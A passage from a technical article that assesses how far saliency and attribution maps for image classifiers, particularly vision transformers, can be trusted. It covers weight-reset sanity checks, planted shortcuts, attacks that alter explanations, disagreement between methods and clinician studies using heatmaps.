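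The papers also differ on preprocessing. The benchmark normalised all images with the standard ImageNet statistics. The HiLRP paper warns that using these statistics on a network trained with differently scaled inputs badly hurts its accuracy and invalidates its maps, and reports matching the preprocessing to each network. Since their Grad-CAM scores are identical, at least one of these descriptions is probably wrong.

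### Tests with a known cause

A better test is to add a feature to the training data that the map should then highlight. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) adds a 5-by-5-pixel marker to the corner of the training images of one class, so that a classifier can learn it as a shortcut. On images with the marker, the trained classifier's map peaked inside that corner 96% of the time for the plain gradient and 100% for Grad-CAM.

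On images without the marker, the figures were 56% and 92%. According to the textbook, this is a reason to trust Grad-CAM more, because it exposes the shortcut even when the marker is missing. That may be right, since a missing marker can be evidence against a class. But a map that highlights the same corner whether or not the marker is there could also mislead someone who wants to know what supported a particular prediction.

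The most detailed test of this kind that includes a vision transformer is still *FunnyBirds*, by Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023). They rendered 50 species of cartoon bird, each with its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail on the same neutral body. They randomly removed parts from half of the training images, so the classifier was trained on birds without beaks, and removing a beak causes none of the usual problems with filled-in patches.

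For each of 500 test images, they removed one part at a time, measured how far the class score fell, and compared each drop with the map's total score for that part. An outline test would be useless here, because the five parts and the body, which carries no information about the species, are all on the bird.

These results are for a ViT-B/16 with 98% accuracy. The class test checks whether a map for another species gives more weight to the parts that species shares with the bird in the image, and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

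| Method | Rank correlation with the effect of removing each part | Class test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient × input | 0.02 | 67% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.30 | 91% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.40 | 48% |
| Chefer and colleagues, 2020 | 0.48 | **95%** |
| Rollout | 0.52 | – |
| RISE | **0.58** | 75% |

(Hesse and colleagues rescale the correlations to run from 0 to 1, so their 0.51 for gradient × input is a correlation of 0.02.)

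Gradient × input was almost useless for ranking the parts, and Grad-CAM did no better than chance on the class test. Hesse and colleagues cite Chefer's group for their Grad-CAM, so the Grad-CAM result probably applies to the version based on last-layer attention. Rollout ranked the parts well even though it ignores the class, which suggests that finding the parts a network uses is easier than finding which class they support.

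Small differences in the table don't mean much. Retraining the same ViT-B/16 changed the correlation for integrated gradients by 0.06, more than the gap between rollout and the method of Chefer and colleagues. Removing one part at a time also misses parts that can substitute for each other.

Recent work on vision transformers suggests that this dependence on the training run can be much stronger. In 2026, Schaffer and colleagues trained many of them on synthetic datasets to find out when explanations match the relevant part of the image and when they are inverted. The training task and the data both affected how likely each outcome was, but changing only the random seed could still switch one to the other. A good localisation score for one trained network is therefore weak evidence about another, even if the two have the same architecture and training data.

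## Checking that a map depends on the model and survives small changes

A map that describes a classifier should change when the classifier's weights change, but stay much the same when the image barely changes. Both properties are easy to check without outlining objects or removing patches.

An edge detector is an image filter that marks sharp changes in brightness. Its output often traces the object in a photo and can pass for an attribution map, although it uses no classifier. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) found that some popular attribution methods produce maps that look very similar to an edge detector's output, and proposed two tests to identify such methods.

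### Resetting the weights

The better-known test works like this:

1. Compute the map with the trained network.
2. Replace the output layer's weights with random numbers and compute the map again, for the same image and class.
3. Reset the next layer down as well, and continue until every layer is random.
4. At each stage, measure how similar the new map is to the original.

By the end, the network has lost everything it learned, so a map that still looks the same can't have depended on it.

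On Inception v3, a CNN trained on ImageNet, the plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backprop, which sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU during the backward pass, failed because it gave almost the same maps even when all the weights were random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backprop map, also failed.

The other test trains a second network on shuffled labels, which it can only memorise. Guided Backprop still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit, although the digit's shape no longer had any systematic link to its label.

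With gradient × input and integrated gradients, a bird's outline stayed visible after several stages of resetting, but the rank correlation between the signed scores fell to about zero almost immediately. The outline remained because both methods multiply by the input. Suppose four patches have inputs of 0, 0, 4 and 5. Trained gradients of 2, −1, 3 and −2 give scores of 0, 0, 12 and −10, while random gradients of −1, 3, −2 and 1 give 0, 0, −8 and 5. Both nonzero scores change sign, but if we plot absolute values, both maps show a blank background and a bright object. Patch embeddings are rarely zero, but a patch with an unusually long embedding will tend to get a large gradient × embedding score even from random weights. It is therefore better to compare signed scores.

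### Noise, skip connections and single objects

A method that outputs pure noise gets an almost perfect result on the reset test, because two maps of noise have nothing in common. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues prove a version of this for SSIM, a common measure of how similar two pictures are. They also blurred the highest-scoring regions and measured how far the prediction fell. Guided Backprop did much better on this test than the plain gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients, but the reset test ranks these methods the other way round. Binder and colleagues conclude that the reset test can show whether the weights affect a map, but shouldn't be used to rank the methods that pass.

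They also point out that resetting the top layers leaves much of the computation intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of empty sky, random layers above them can't make it affect the output, so a faithful map should give the patch a low score before and after the reset. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose two equally large groups of neurons feed a random layer, and one group's activations are ten times as strong. When the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group's total exceeds it at most about 3% of the time.

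Residual connections preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues reset one layer inside a ResNet-34, the class scores stayed strongly correlated with the original ones. The relevance map barely changed, which was appropriate given that correlation. A ViT-B/16 has 24 residual additions, so resetting a single block may be a weak test there too.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to fix the test. One version resets layers from the input upwards and averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing the maps. This reduced the largest difference in SSIM between methods from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one CNN and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another, so noise accounts for only a small part of the gap. Another version uses no similarity measure and instead resets all the weights and checks whether the entropy of the scores'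 histogram rises, as it should if the map becomes less orderly.

The choice of images also matters. In a photo of one centred object, even a random network may respond mostly to the object, because there is little else to respond to. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore paired small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a CNN on labels that depended on only one of the two. Guided Backprop passed this test, highlighting only the espresso in the trained network but both pictures in an untrained one. This shows that Guided Backprop can depend on the weights, but not that it does so on ordinary photographs. Yona and Greenfeld suspect that the test, when done carefully, is too easy to distinguish between existing methods.

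### The test on vision transformers

*Playing the network backward* includes the most useful comparison, using a ViT-B/16 and 565 ImageNet photographs. The first column of numbers is the rank correlation between absolute scores before and after the reset, where zero means no similarity. The second is the deletion area, calculated from the class score over the top 20% of removals, where lower is better.

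| Method | Similarity after reset | Deletion area |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain gradient | −0.003 | 8.08 |
| Transformer-MM | −0.009 | 7.62 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.010 | 7.02 |
| LRP with the γ-rule | 0.027 | 6.64 |
| AttnLRP | 0.124 | **6.43** |
| αβ-LRP | 0.454 | 6.97 |

(αβ-LRP is a form of relevance propagation that weights positive and negative contributions separately.)

The plain gradient scores almost perfectly on the reset test but worst on deletion. αβ-LRP maps stay the most similar after the reset of all the methods tested, yet αβ-LRP clearly beats the gradient on deletion. Rollout (0.120) and integrated gradients (0.272) maps also stay somewhat similar after the reset.

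Passing the test is not sufficient to show that a method ranks patches correctly. Multiplying all of a passing method's scores by −1 reverses its ranking of the patches, but the new method still passes because the rank correlation between the maps before and after the reset stays the same. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) also calls the test necessary but not sufficient.

The reset in the ViT-B/16 experiment was also incomplete. The query, key and value weights kept their trained values, as did LayerNorm and the position vectors. However, another passage in the paper describes resetting the query, key and value weights in the last block. This mistake is easy to make because PyTorch's standard attention module doesn't store these weights in an ordinary linear layer, so a loop that resets every linear layer will skip them. The weights that weren't reset may explain some of the remaining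 similarity, especially for rollout, which depends directly on the queries and keys.

The result can also depend on the similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tests a small vision transformer that produces its own importance map. After a full reset, the map's rank correlation with the original was negative, and the overlap between the top 10% of patches was 0.109, about what chance would give. Yet the cosine similarity was still 0.963, which on its own would look like a clear failure. Cosine similarity is high for any two smooth, positive maps. For example, scores of 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9 have a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the same scores in reverse order.

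The choice of similarity measure can change how similar two maps appear. On a CNN, *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports a method whose maps before and after resetting the last three layers had a rank correlation of about 1.00 but an SSIM of only 0.45 to 0.56. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026), which includes vision transformers, measures change as one minus the absolute correlation, so a signed map that reversed completely would count as unchanged. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found higher similarity with ordinary correlation than with rank correlation for the same maps. Rank correlation with its sign kept, together with the overlap of the top-ranked patches, is a reasonable choice.

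### Redrawing a map without changing the prediction

Someone can alter an image too slightly for people to notice, keep the prediction and still get a very different map. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) demonstrated this, and *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski and colleagues, 2019) explained it through the curvature of the network's output. For a small change δ to the input x,

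S(x + δ) ≈ S(x) + ∇S · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

∇S(x + δ) ≈ ∇S(x) + Hδ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. If δ is perpendicular to the gradient, the term ∇S · δ is zero and the score changes only through the last term, which is quadratic in δ. The gradient changes by Hδ, which can be large if the curvature is high.

If the score is S = a + 50b², its gradient at a = 1 and b = 0 is (1, 0), so only a seems to matter. Raising b to 0.02 changes the score only from 1 to 1.02, but the gradient becomes (1, 2), and b now looks twice as important as a. With S = a + 0.5b², the same change in b would change the gradient only to (1, 0.02).

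In a linear classifier, the gradient is the same for every input, so no such attack is possible. Ghorbani and colleagues tested a deep network on 1,000 small photographs, comparing the direction that changes the map fastest with the direction that changes the prediction fastest. The two were nearly perpendicular, so an attacker can change one with little effect on the other.

Dombrowski and colleagues reduce the curvature by replacing ReLU, whose slope jumps at zero, with softplus, a smooth function. The second derivative of softplus is at most β/4, where β controls its sharpness. Vision transformers usually use GELU, which is already smooth and has a second derivative of at most about 0.8. But attention and LayerNorm also add curvature, which can build up over many blocks, so a smooth activation alone doesn't make the maps stable.

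*eXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) provides the clearest evidence on a vision transformer, using an attack that doesn't need the network's weights. For a photo of a dog whose second most likely class is "cat", the attack takes a picture that the network classifies as a cat with high confidence, finds the pixels with the highest positive scores, and blends them into the dog photo at a weight of 3% to 15%. This changed maps from the plain gradient, integrated gradients and a SHAP-based method much more than Gaussian noise did, while the classifier's confidence mostly changed by less than 5%. The effect was larger on a ViT-B/16 than on a ResNet-18.

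Some of that change may be legitimate, since the added pixels are evidence for "cat". The alteration can also become visible at the higher blending weights. Pesce and colleagues add up differences between pixel scores, which doesn't show how often the most important patch changed. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) describes a stronger kind of attack, which moves CLIP's maps towards regions the attacker chooses. CLIP's image encoder can be a CNN or a vision transformer.

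A map that changes when the image is slightly altered can still be correct. In the example with 50b², both gradients are correct for their own inputs, but a map for one image doesn't necessarily hold for an almost identical one. If the old map does better than the new one in a deletion test on the altered image, the new one is probably misleading.

Most users don't face an attacker, but compression and camera noise also change images slightly. A simple check is to add slight noise to the image several times, confirm that the prediction stays the same, and compare the top patches. SmoothGrad should help, because averaging over noisy copies lowers the curvature. But stability doesn't prove faithfulness either, since a map that never changes would also pass this check.

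### When methods disagree

Two methods can give very different maps for the same prediction. In a retinal scan shown in *qZACH-ViT*, gradient and occlusion methods highlighted a narrow region near the bottom, while Grad-CAM and the network's built-in map were much more diffuse.

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) measures agreement by rank correlation and by the share of pairs that both methods put in the same order. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) also uses the overlap between the top k features, divided by k, with stricter versions that require matching signs or ranks. These measures can give opposite answers. Suppose one map ranks eight patches in the order A B C D E F G H:

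| Order in the other map | Rank correlation | Pairs in the same order | Overlap of the top 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C D A B E F G H | 0.81 | 86% | 0% |
| A B H G F E D C | 0.17 | 46% | 100% |

The overlap matters more if the goal is only to name the most important patches. It should be compared with chance, because two random maps of 196 patches share about two of their top 20 on average.

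Methods can share an error, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems. In the saturation example, the gradient, gradient × input and covering one input at a time agree, but all three miss what the inputs contribute together. A majority vote would reject integrated gradients, the only one of the four methods that detects this joint contribution. Agreement is stronger evidence when the methods have little in common, such as a gradient map and a map made by removing tokens.

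*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* proposes training networks so that different explanation methods give similar results. This may make the maps less confusing, but the agreement is then no longer independent evidence, because the training produced it.

The gradient's length and gradient × input can rank patches differently and both be correct, because one measures sensitivity and the other estimates contribution. Averaging the two maps would give scores that measure neither. If both methods are meant to predict the same thing, such as the drop in the class score when a patch is removed, at least one is wrong wherever they differ. Removing the patches they disagree about most can show which prediction was closer.

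### An order for the checks

It makes sense to start with checks that can reject a map with little effort, and to compare two methods only when both use the same class and target.

| Check | What a bad result rules out | What a good result rules out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Print the raw scores before scaling | Using the map at all, if every score is practically zero | A blank map that scaling has made look normal |
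| Reset all the weights, including queries, keys and values | Using the map as evidence of what the network learned, if it hardly changes | A pure image filter, but not a wrong ranking |
| Add slight noise without changing the prediction | Singling out individual patches, if the top ones keep changing | Ordinary instability, but not deliberate manipulation |
| Compare with a different kind of method | Relying on either map without further tests, if both should measure the same thing | An error that affects only one method, but not a shared one |
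| Remove patches by attention masking and compare with random order | Using the ranking to find patches the classifier depends on, if it does no better than random | A ranking with no relation to the classifier's behaviour, but not errors in the sizes of the scores |

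## Using patch scores as evidence about a classifier

Even a faithful map only ranks the patches in one image. People often use such maps to support much broader claims, which also need other evidence.

| Claim | What it needs besides the map |
| --- | --- |
| The object is here | Outlines that people have drawn on similar images |
| These patches affected this prediction | Removing them from this image, and removing equal areas elsewhere for comparison |
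| The classifier relies on a shortcut in general | Adding and removing the suspected feature in many images, including those where the map didn't highlight it |
| The classifier can be trusted | Its error rate where people will use it, and a tested way to catch individual errors |

A faithful map may not show where the object is, as in the sink and faucet example. A classifier can also depend on the right part of an X-ray and still misclassify the image.

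The easiest claim to check is that a map shows where a finding is. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a ViT-B/16 and a CNN to detect 14 findings in chest X-rays. They made Grad-CAM maps for 520 findings that radiologists had outlined. The map's peak fell inside the outline for 38% of the findings with the ViT and 58% with the CNN. When other radiologists marked a single point for each finding, the point fell inside the outline 89% of the time.

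### A hospital marker, from map to conclusion

Suppose a ViT-B/16 classifies chest X-rays, and its developers map the patch scores for 200 X-rays it labelled as pneumonia. (The numbers are invented.) Every X-ray has a hospital marker in one corner, covering 4 of the 196 patches. The highest-scoring patch lies on the marker in 40 of the 200 images, compared with about 4 expected if the scores were random.

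In those 40 images, covering the marker lowers the predicted probability of pneumonia by 0.31 on average, while covering four random patches, an equal area, lowers it by only 0.02. This difference is good evidence that these 40 predictions depend on the marker's corner.

This result is weaker evidence that the marker itself is responsible, because a grey square in a corner may also affect the classifier, and the random squares mostly landed elsewhere. Covering the same corner in X-rays without a marker would show how much the square itself affects the classifier. Attention masking would avoid using a square.

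The developers also haven't tested the other 160 images. If covering the marker in those images lowers the probability by 0.01, the average drop over all 200 is 0.07. If the maps missed the marker there and covering it lowers the probability by 0.30, the average drop is about 0.30. So "40 of 200" doesn't mean that the classifier uses the marker 20% of the time.

A drop of 0.31 doesn't show how many diagnoses would change. With a cutoff of 0.5, a fall from 0.95 to 0.64 leaves the label the same, but a fall from 0.70 to 0.39 reverses it.

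To find out whether the classifier relies on the marker in general, the developers could paste it into unmarked X-rays that the classifier labels healthy and count how many switch to pneumonia. To measure how much harm the shortcut does, they would also need labelled X-rays from other hospitals. If the marker identifies a ward with many pneumonia patients, using it may improve accuracy at this hospital but reduce accuracy at others.

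### Shortcuts that nobody suspected

In this example, the maps led the developers to the shortcut. To test whether maps can reveal shortcuts, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted some in the training data of CNNs (*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, 2022). They used hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

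To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, they added the signal to images the network had assigned to other classes. They called the network spurious if more than 85% of these images switched to the signal's class, and normal if fewer than 10% switched for any of the signals.

On images with the tag, the spurious networks' maps did highlight it. Adebayo and colleagues used SSIM, where 1 means identical, to compare plain gradient maps with an ideal map showing only the tag. The spurious networks' maps scored 0.65 for hand X-rays and 0.71 for dog photographs. Maps from normal networks, which didn't rely on the tag, scored 0.56 and 0.76, so on the dog photographs they matched the ideal map slightly better than the spurious networks' maps did. A map that highlights a hospital marker is therefore weak evidence that the classifier uses it, and most of the support in the pneumonia example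 comes from the covering test.

The blurred background was hard to detect even for someone who knew about it. A heatmap can mark the background as important, but it can't show that the blur is the reason.

Someone looking for an unknown shortcut may also have only images that don't contain it. On such images, maps from spurious and normal networks had a similarity of 0.32 to 0.42 for the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal the problem. This is debatable because, by their own rule of thumb, these values mean only weak similarity. But someone with a single network has no normal copy to compare it with, and a difference between two maps wouldn't identify a hospital tag as the cause.

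They also asked 200 people how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). For a network that relied on a spurious shortcut, the median rating was 4 when people saw only its predictions. It was 3 when they saw SmoothGrad maps, whether or not they had been warned about possible shortcuts. The maps seem to have made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the network. The median fell to 2 only for people who had been warned and used TCAV, a method that tests how much a user-chosen concept affects the predictions.

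*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown shortcuts. Both conclusions could be right if explanations contain traces of a shortcut that a systematic comparison can find but a person looking at heatmaps would miss.

### Predicting what a classifier will do

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) measured understanding more directly. Its 1,150 online participants studied images together with a CNN's predictions, then tried to predict the CNN's output for new images. Some participants also saw maps while studying, but none saw them during the test. In one task, the CNN used the background to distinguish huskies from wolves. Another task used leaves from two plant families, and a third used two species of fox that the CNN often confused.

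These are the percentages of correct guesses after three rounds of study:

| Task | No map | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Grad-CAM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Husky or wolf | 62.9 | 73.3 | 78.0 | **84.1** |
| Leaves | 78.6 | 82.4 | **86.3** | 82.4 |
| Foxes | 58.8 | 58.2 | 61.4 | 54.1 |

Over all three rounds, Grad-CAM raised participants' accuracy at predicting the classifier's output on huskies and wolves by about a third. This is encouraging for shortcut detection, because participants had to work out the rule from examples. But the background was easy to see in every photo, and participants didn't have to decide whether the classifier's behaviour was a problem. None of the six methods helped significantly on the foxes.

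Maps that did better on the deletion test weren't more useful. Colin and colleagues suggest that the maps failed on the foxes because they show which patches matter to the classifier's output but not which features in those patches matter. Two foxes' ears may occupy the same patches, and the map doesn't show whether their colour or shape mattered. In support of this, maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike.

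The same limit applies to the explanation of a mistake in *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging*, by Barekatain and Glocker. A transformer pretrained with DINO labelled a monocyte, a type of white blood cell, as an immature granulocyte with 67% confidence. Grad-CAM highlighted the area around the nucleus, and Barekatain and Glocker suggest that the network misread the cell's shape and granularity. This may be true, but a network that misread the cell's colour could produce the same map. Altering one property of the cell at a time would be a better test.

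### Choosing a model by its maps

Barekatain and Glocker mainly wanted to find the best combination of model and explanation method. They fine-tuned four transformers and tested two explanation methods on 520 images of blood cells and 117 breast ultrasound images. Lower deletion scores and higher insertion scores are better.

| Test | Method | ViT | DeiT | DINO | Swin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
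| Cells, deletion | Grad-CAM | 0.60 | **0.38** | **0.27** | 0.82 |
| | Gradient Attention Rollout | **0.42** | 0.52 | 0.36 | **0.60** |
| Cells, insertion | Grad-CAM | 0.44 | **0.60** | **0.75** | 0.52 |
| | Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.45 | **0.56** |
| Ultrasound, deletion | Grad-CAM | 0.63 | **0.61** | **0.51** | 0.65 |
| | Gradient Attention Rollout | **0.61** | 0.63 | 0.60 | **0.56** |
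| Ultrasound, insertion | Grad-CAM | **0.65** | **0.67** | **0.72** | **0.69** |
| | Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.50 |

They conclude that Grad-CAM consistently does better across all four architectures, but their results don't support this. Grad-CAM wins ten of the 16 comparisons, ties one and loses five. On deletion, it loses for both ViT and Swin on both sets of images. They also don't include a random baseline, which was essential for interpreting the results in the breast MRI study by Poolpol and colleagues.

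Barekatain and Glocker also recommend considering the quality of explanations when choosing a model, since DINO had the best Grad-CAM scores. But areas under the deletion and insertion curves aren't comparable between classifiers, and the four models also differ in size. On ultrasound, DINO was 80.8% accurate and Swin 89.7%, so a hospital that chose DINO for its maps could lose about nine percentage points of accuracy, even though DINO's higher scores may be a result of how the test works.

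### Spotting mistakes

Maps would be valuable if they helped people notice wrong predictions. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, tested this in 19 online studies with 50 participants each. In one, participants saw a CNN's prediction for a photo of a bird, with a Grad-CAM map but no species name. They believed 72% of the correct predictions and 67% of the wrong ones. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias. But no group judged predictions without an explanation, so some of the trust may be a general tendency to agree.

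In another study, participants saw maps for four possible species and had to choose the right one. They succeeded 71% of the time when the CNN's prediction was correct, but only 26% of the time when it was wrong. Chance was 25%. When the CNN was wrong, they could still identify its prediction 54% of the time. The maps therefore gave some information about what the CNN had predicted, but almost none about the right answer when it was mistaken.

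### Heatmaps in the clinic

Clinicians know more about their images than online participants know about birds, so they might use maps better. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Most used heatmaps or similar attributions, and 33 had ten or fewer clinicians.

Explanations increased trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it explicitly. They also reportedly improved decisions in 23 of 34 studies, but this probably overstates their effect. In one of the 23, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRIs. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the AI's predictions and 88.5% with SmoothGrad maps added. Nearly all the improvement came from the predictions, and the gain from adding the maps wasn't statistically significant. Of the changes of mind that the maps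 prompted, 31% were incorrect.

The results are more worrying when the AI is wrong. Ud Din and colleagues describe an experiment with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions in which heatmaps didn't reduce over-reliance on incorrect suggestions. The researchers had designed these heatmaps by hand, so an unfaithful gradient method can't explain the failure. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes another experiment, in which clinicians who saw predictions from a systematically biased AI were 61.7% accurate. Adding explanations raised this to 63.9%, which was not a significant improvement.

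A press release from the Radiological Society of North America reports a trade-off between two kinds of AI explanation in chest X-ray diagnosis. When the AI was right, physicians were 92.8% accurate with explanations that pointed to part of the image and 85.3% accurate with explanations based on typical examples. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy was 23.6% and 26.1%, respectively. Explanations that pointed to part of the image made physicians trust the advice faster, whether it was right or wrong.

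The strongest evidence for heatmaps comes from a 2026 mammography study by Pesapane and colleagues. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive*, six radiologists read 200 examinations unaided, then with AI advice, and then with AI advice and Grad-CAM maps. The researchers had secretly altered 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. When radiologists saw the advice before making their own decision, it misled them in 36.1% of the altered cases without maps and 17.8% with maps.

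That is a large effect, but the phases always came in the same order, so practice may explain part of it. The altered recommendations may also have been easier to catch than real errors. If the maps still corresponded to the AI's original output, the radiologists could have noticed that they didn't match the altered advice. A real error wouldn't produce this mismatch, because the map would correspond to the same wrong output.

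Other kinds of explanation may do better. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with AI predictions alone and 82.7% when explanations were added, a small but significant improvement (Cohen's d = 0.29). With explanations, 34 did better, 20 did worse and 22 stayed the same. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes a study of skin disease in which explanations affected non-experts and primary care providers differently.

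A heatmap can also make people reject a correct answer. *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (2026) includes a lesion that its classifier correctly labeled malignant. Seven of eight readers thought the heatmap highlighted the wrong region, and seven kept their original diagnosis of benign. This is one case selected because it went badly, so it doesn't show how often such rejections happen.

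### Whether a plausible map means a correct prediction

A hospital could skip the human reader and have software raise an alarm when a map looks implausible. Chapagai and colleagues tested this at the hospital whose X-rays they had used for training and at two external sites, Stanford and Hanoi, with 303,768 decisions per model. They measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest:

enrichment = (share of the map's total score inside the chest) / (share of the image that the chest covers)

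If 72% of the score lies in a chest that fills 45% of the image, the enrichment is 1.6. A uniform map gets 1.

They then compared correct and false alerts. For the ViT, a randomly chosen correct alert had higher enrichment than a randomly chosen false one 52% to 54% of the time, depending on the site, where 50% would be chance. The ViT's confidence, measured by how far its output was above the cutoff, was higher for the correct alert 65% to 69% of the time. Adding enrichment to an error detector based on confidence made practically no difference. For both models, the results rule out an improvement of more than about one percentage point on this measure.

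For the CNN, adding enrichment could even do harm. At the training hospital, maps more concentrated on the chest went with slightly more errors once confidence was taken into account, but in Hanoi they went with fewer. A detector calibrated at the training hospital therefore did worse in Hanoi with enrichment than without it.

Enrichment is a crude measure because a map that highlights the wrong lung still counts as plausible. The ViT's Grad-CAM maps were also close to uniform, although LIME and SHAP maps did no better at identifying false alerts. Chapagai and colleagues didn't test methods designed for transformers, so a better map or a better summary of the map might still help.

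Some failures wouldn't show up in any map of patch scores. At Stanford, the ViT missed every case of edema, or fluid in the lungs, even though it ranked an X-ray with edema above one without it 76% of the time. The problem was the cutoff, which Chapagai and colleagues had set at the training hospital. Fixing it requires labelled X-rays from the new hospital.

### Why use maps at all

Gradient maps are a quick way to find something worth testing. Computing them for 200 X-rays takes 200 forward and 200 backward passes, while covering every patch in turn takes 39,200 forward passes. In the marker example, the maps led the developers to one corner, and they needed only a short covering test to check it. A false lead does little harm if the developers test it before acting on it.

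The maps may show developers a marker but not a blurred background or a badly chosen cutoff, so finding nothing suspicious in the maps is weak evidence that the classifier is sound.

The case for heatmaps is weaker when the user can't run further tests. A radiologist with one heatmap can judge only whether it looks reasonable, and false alerts often come with reasonable-looking heatmaps. Before a hospital adds heatmaps to its software, it should compare radiologists who see them with radiologists who see the same predictions without them. The comparison should include enough wrong predictions to measure whether radiologists catch the errors.

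User demand for explanations is a poor substitute for such a trial. Participants in the *HIVE* studies said they would choose a classifier without explanations only if it were more accurate than one with them, by an average of 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses and 10.9 for high-risk ones. Yet the Grad-CAM maps had barely helped them find the right answer when the classifier was wrong.
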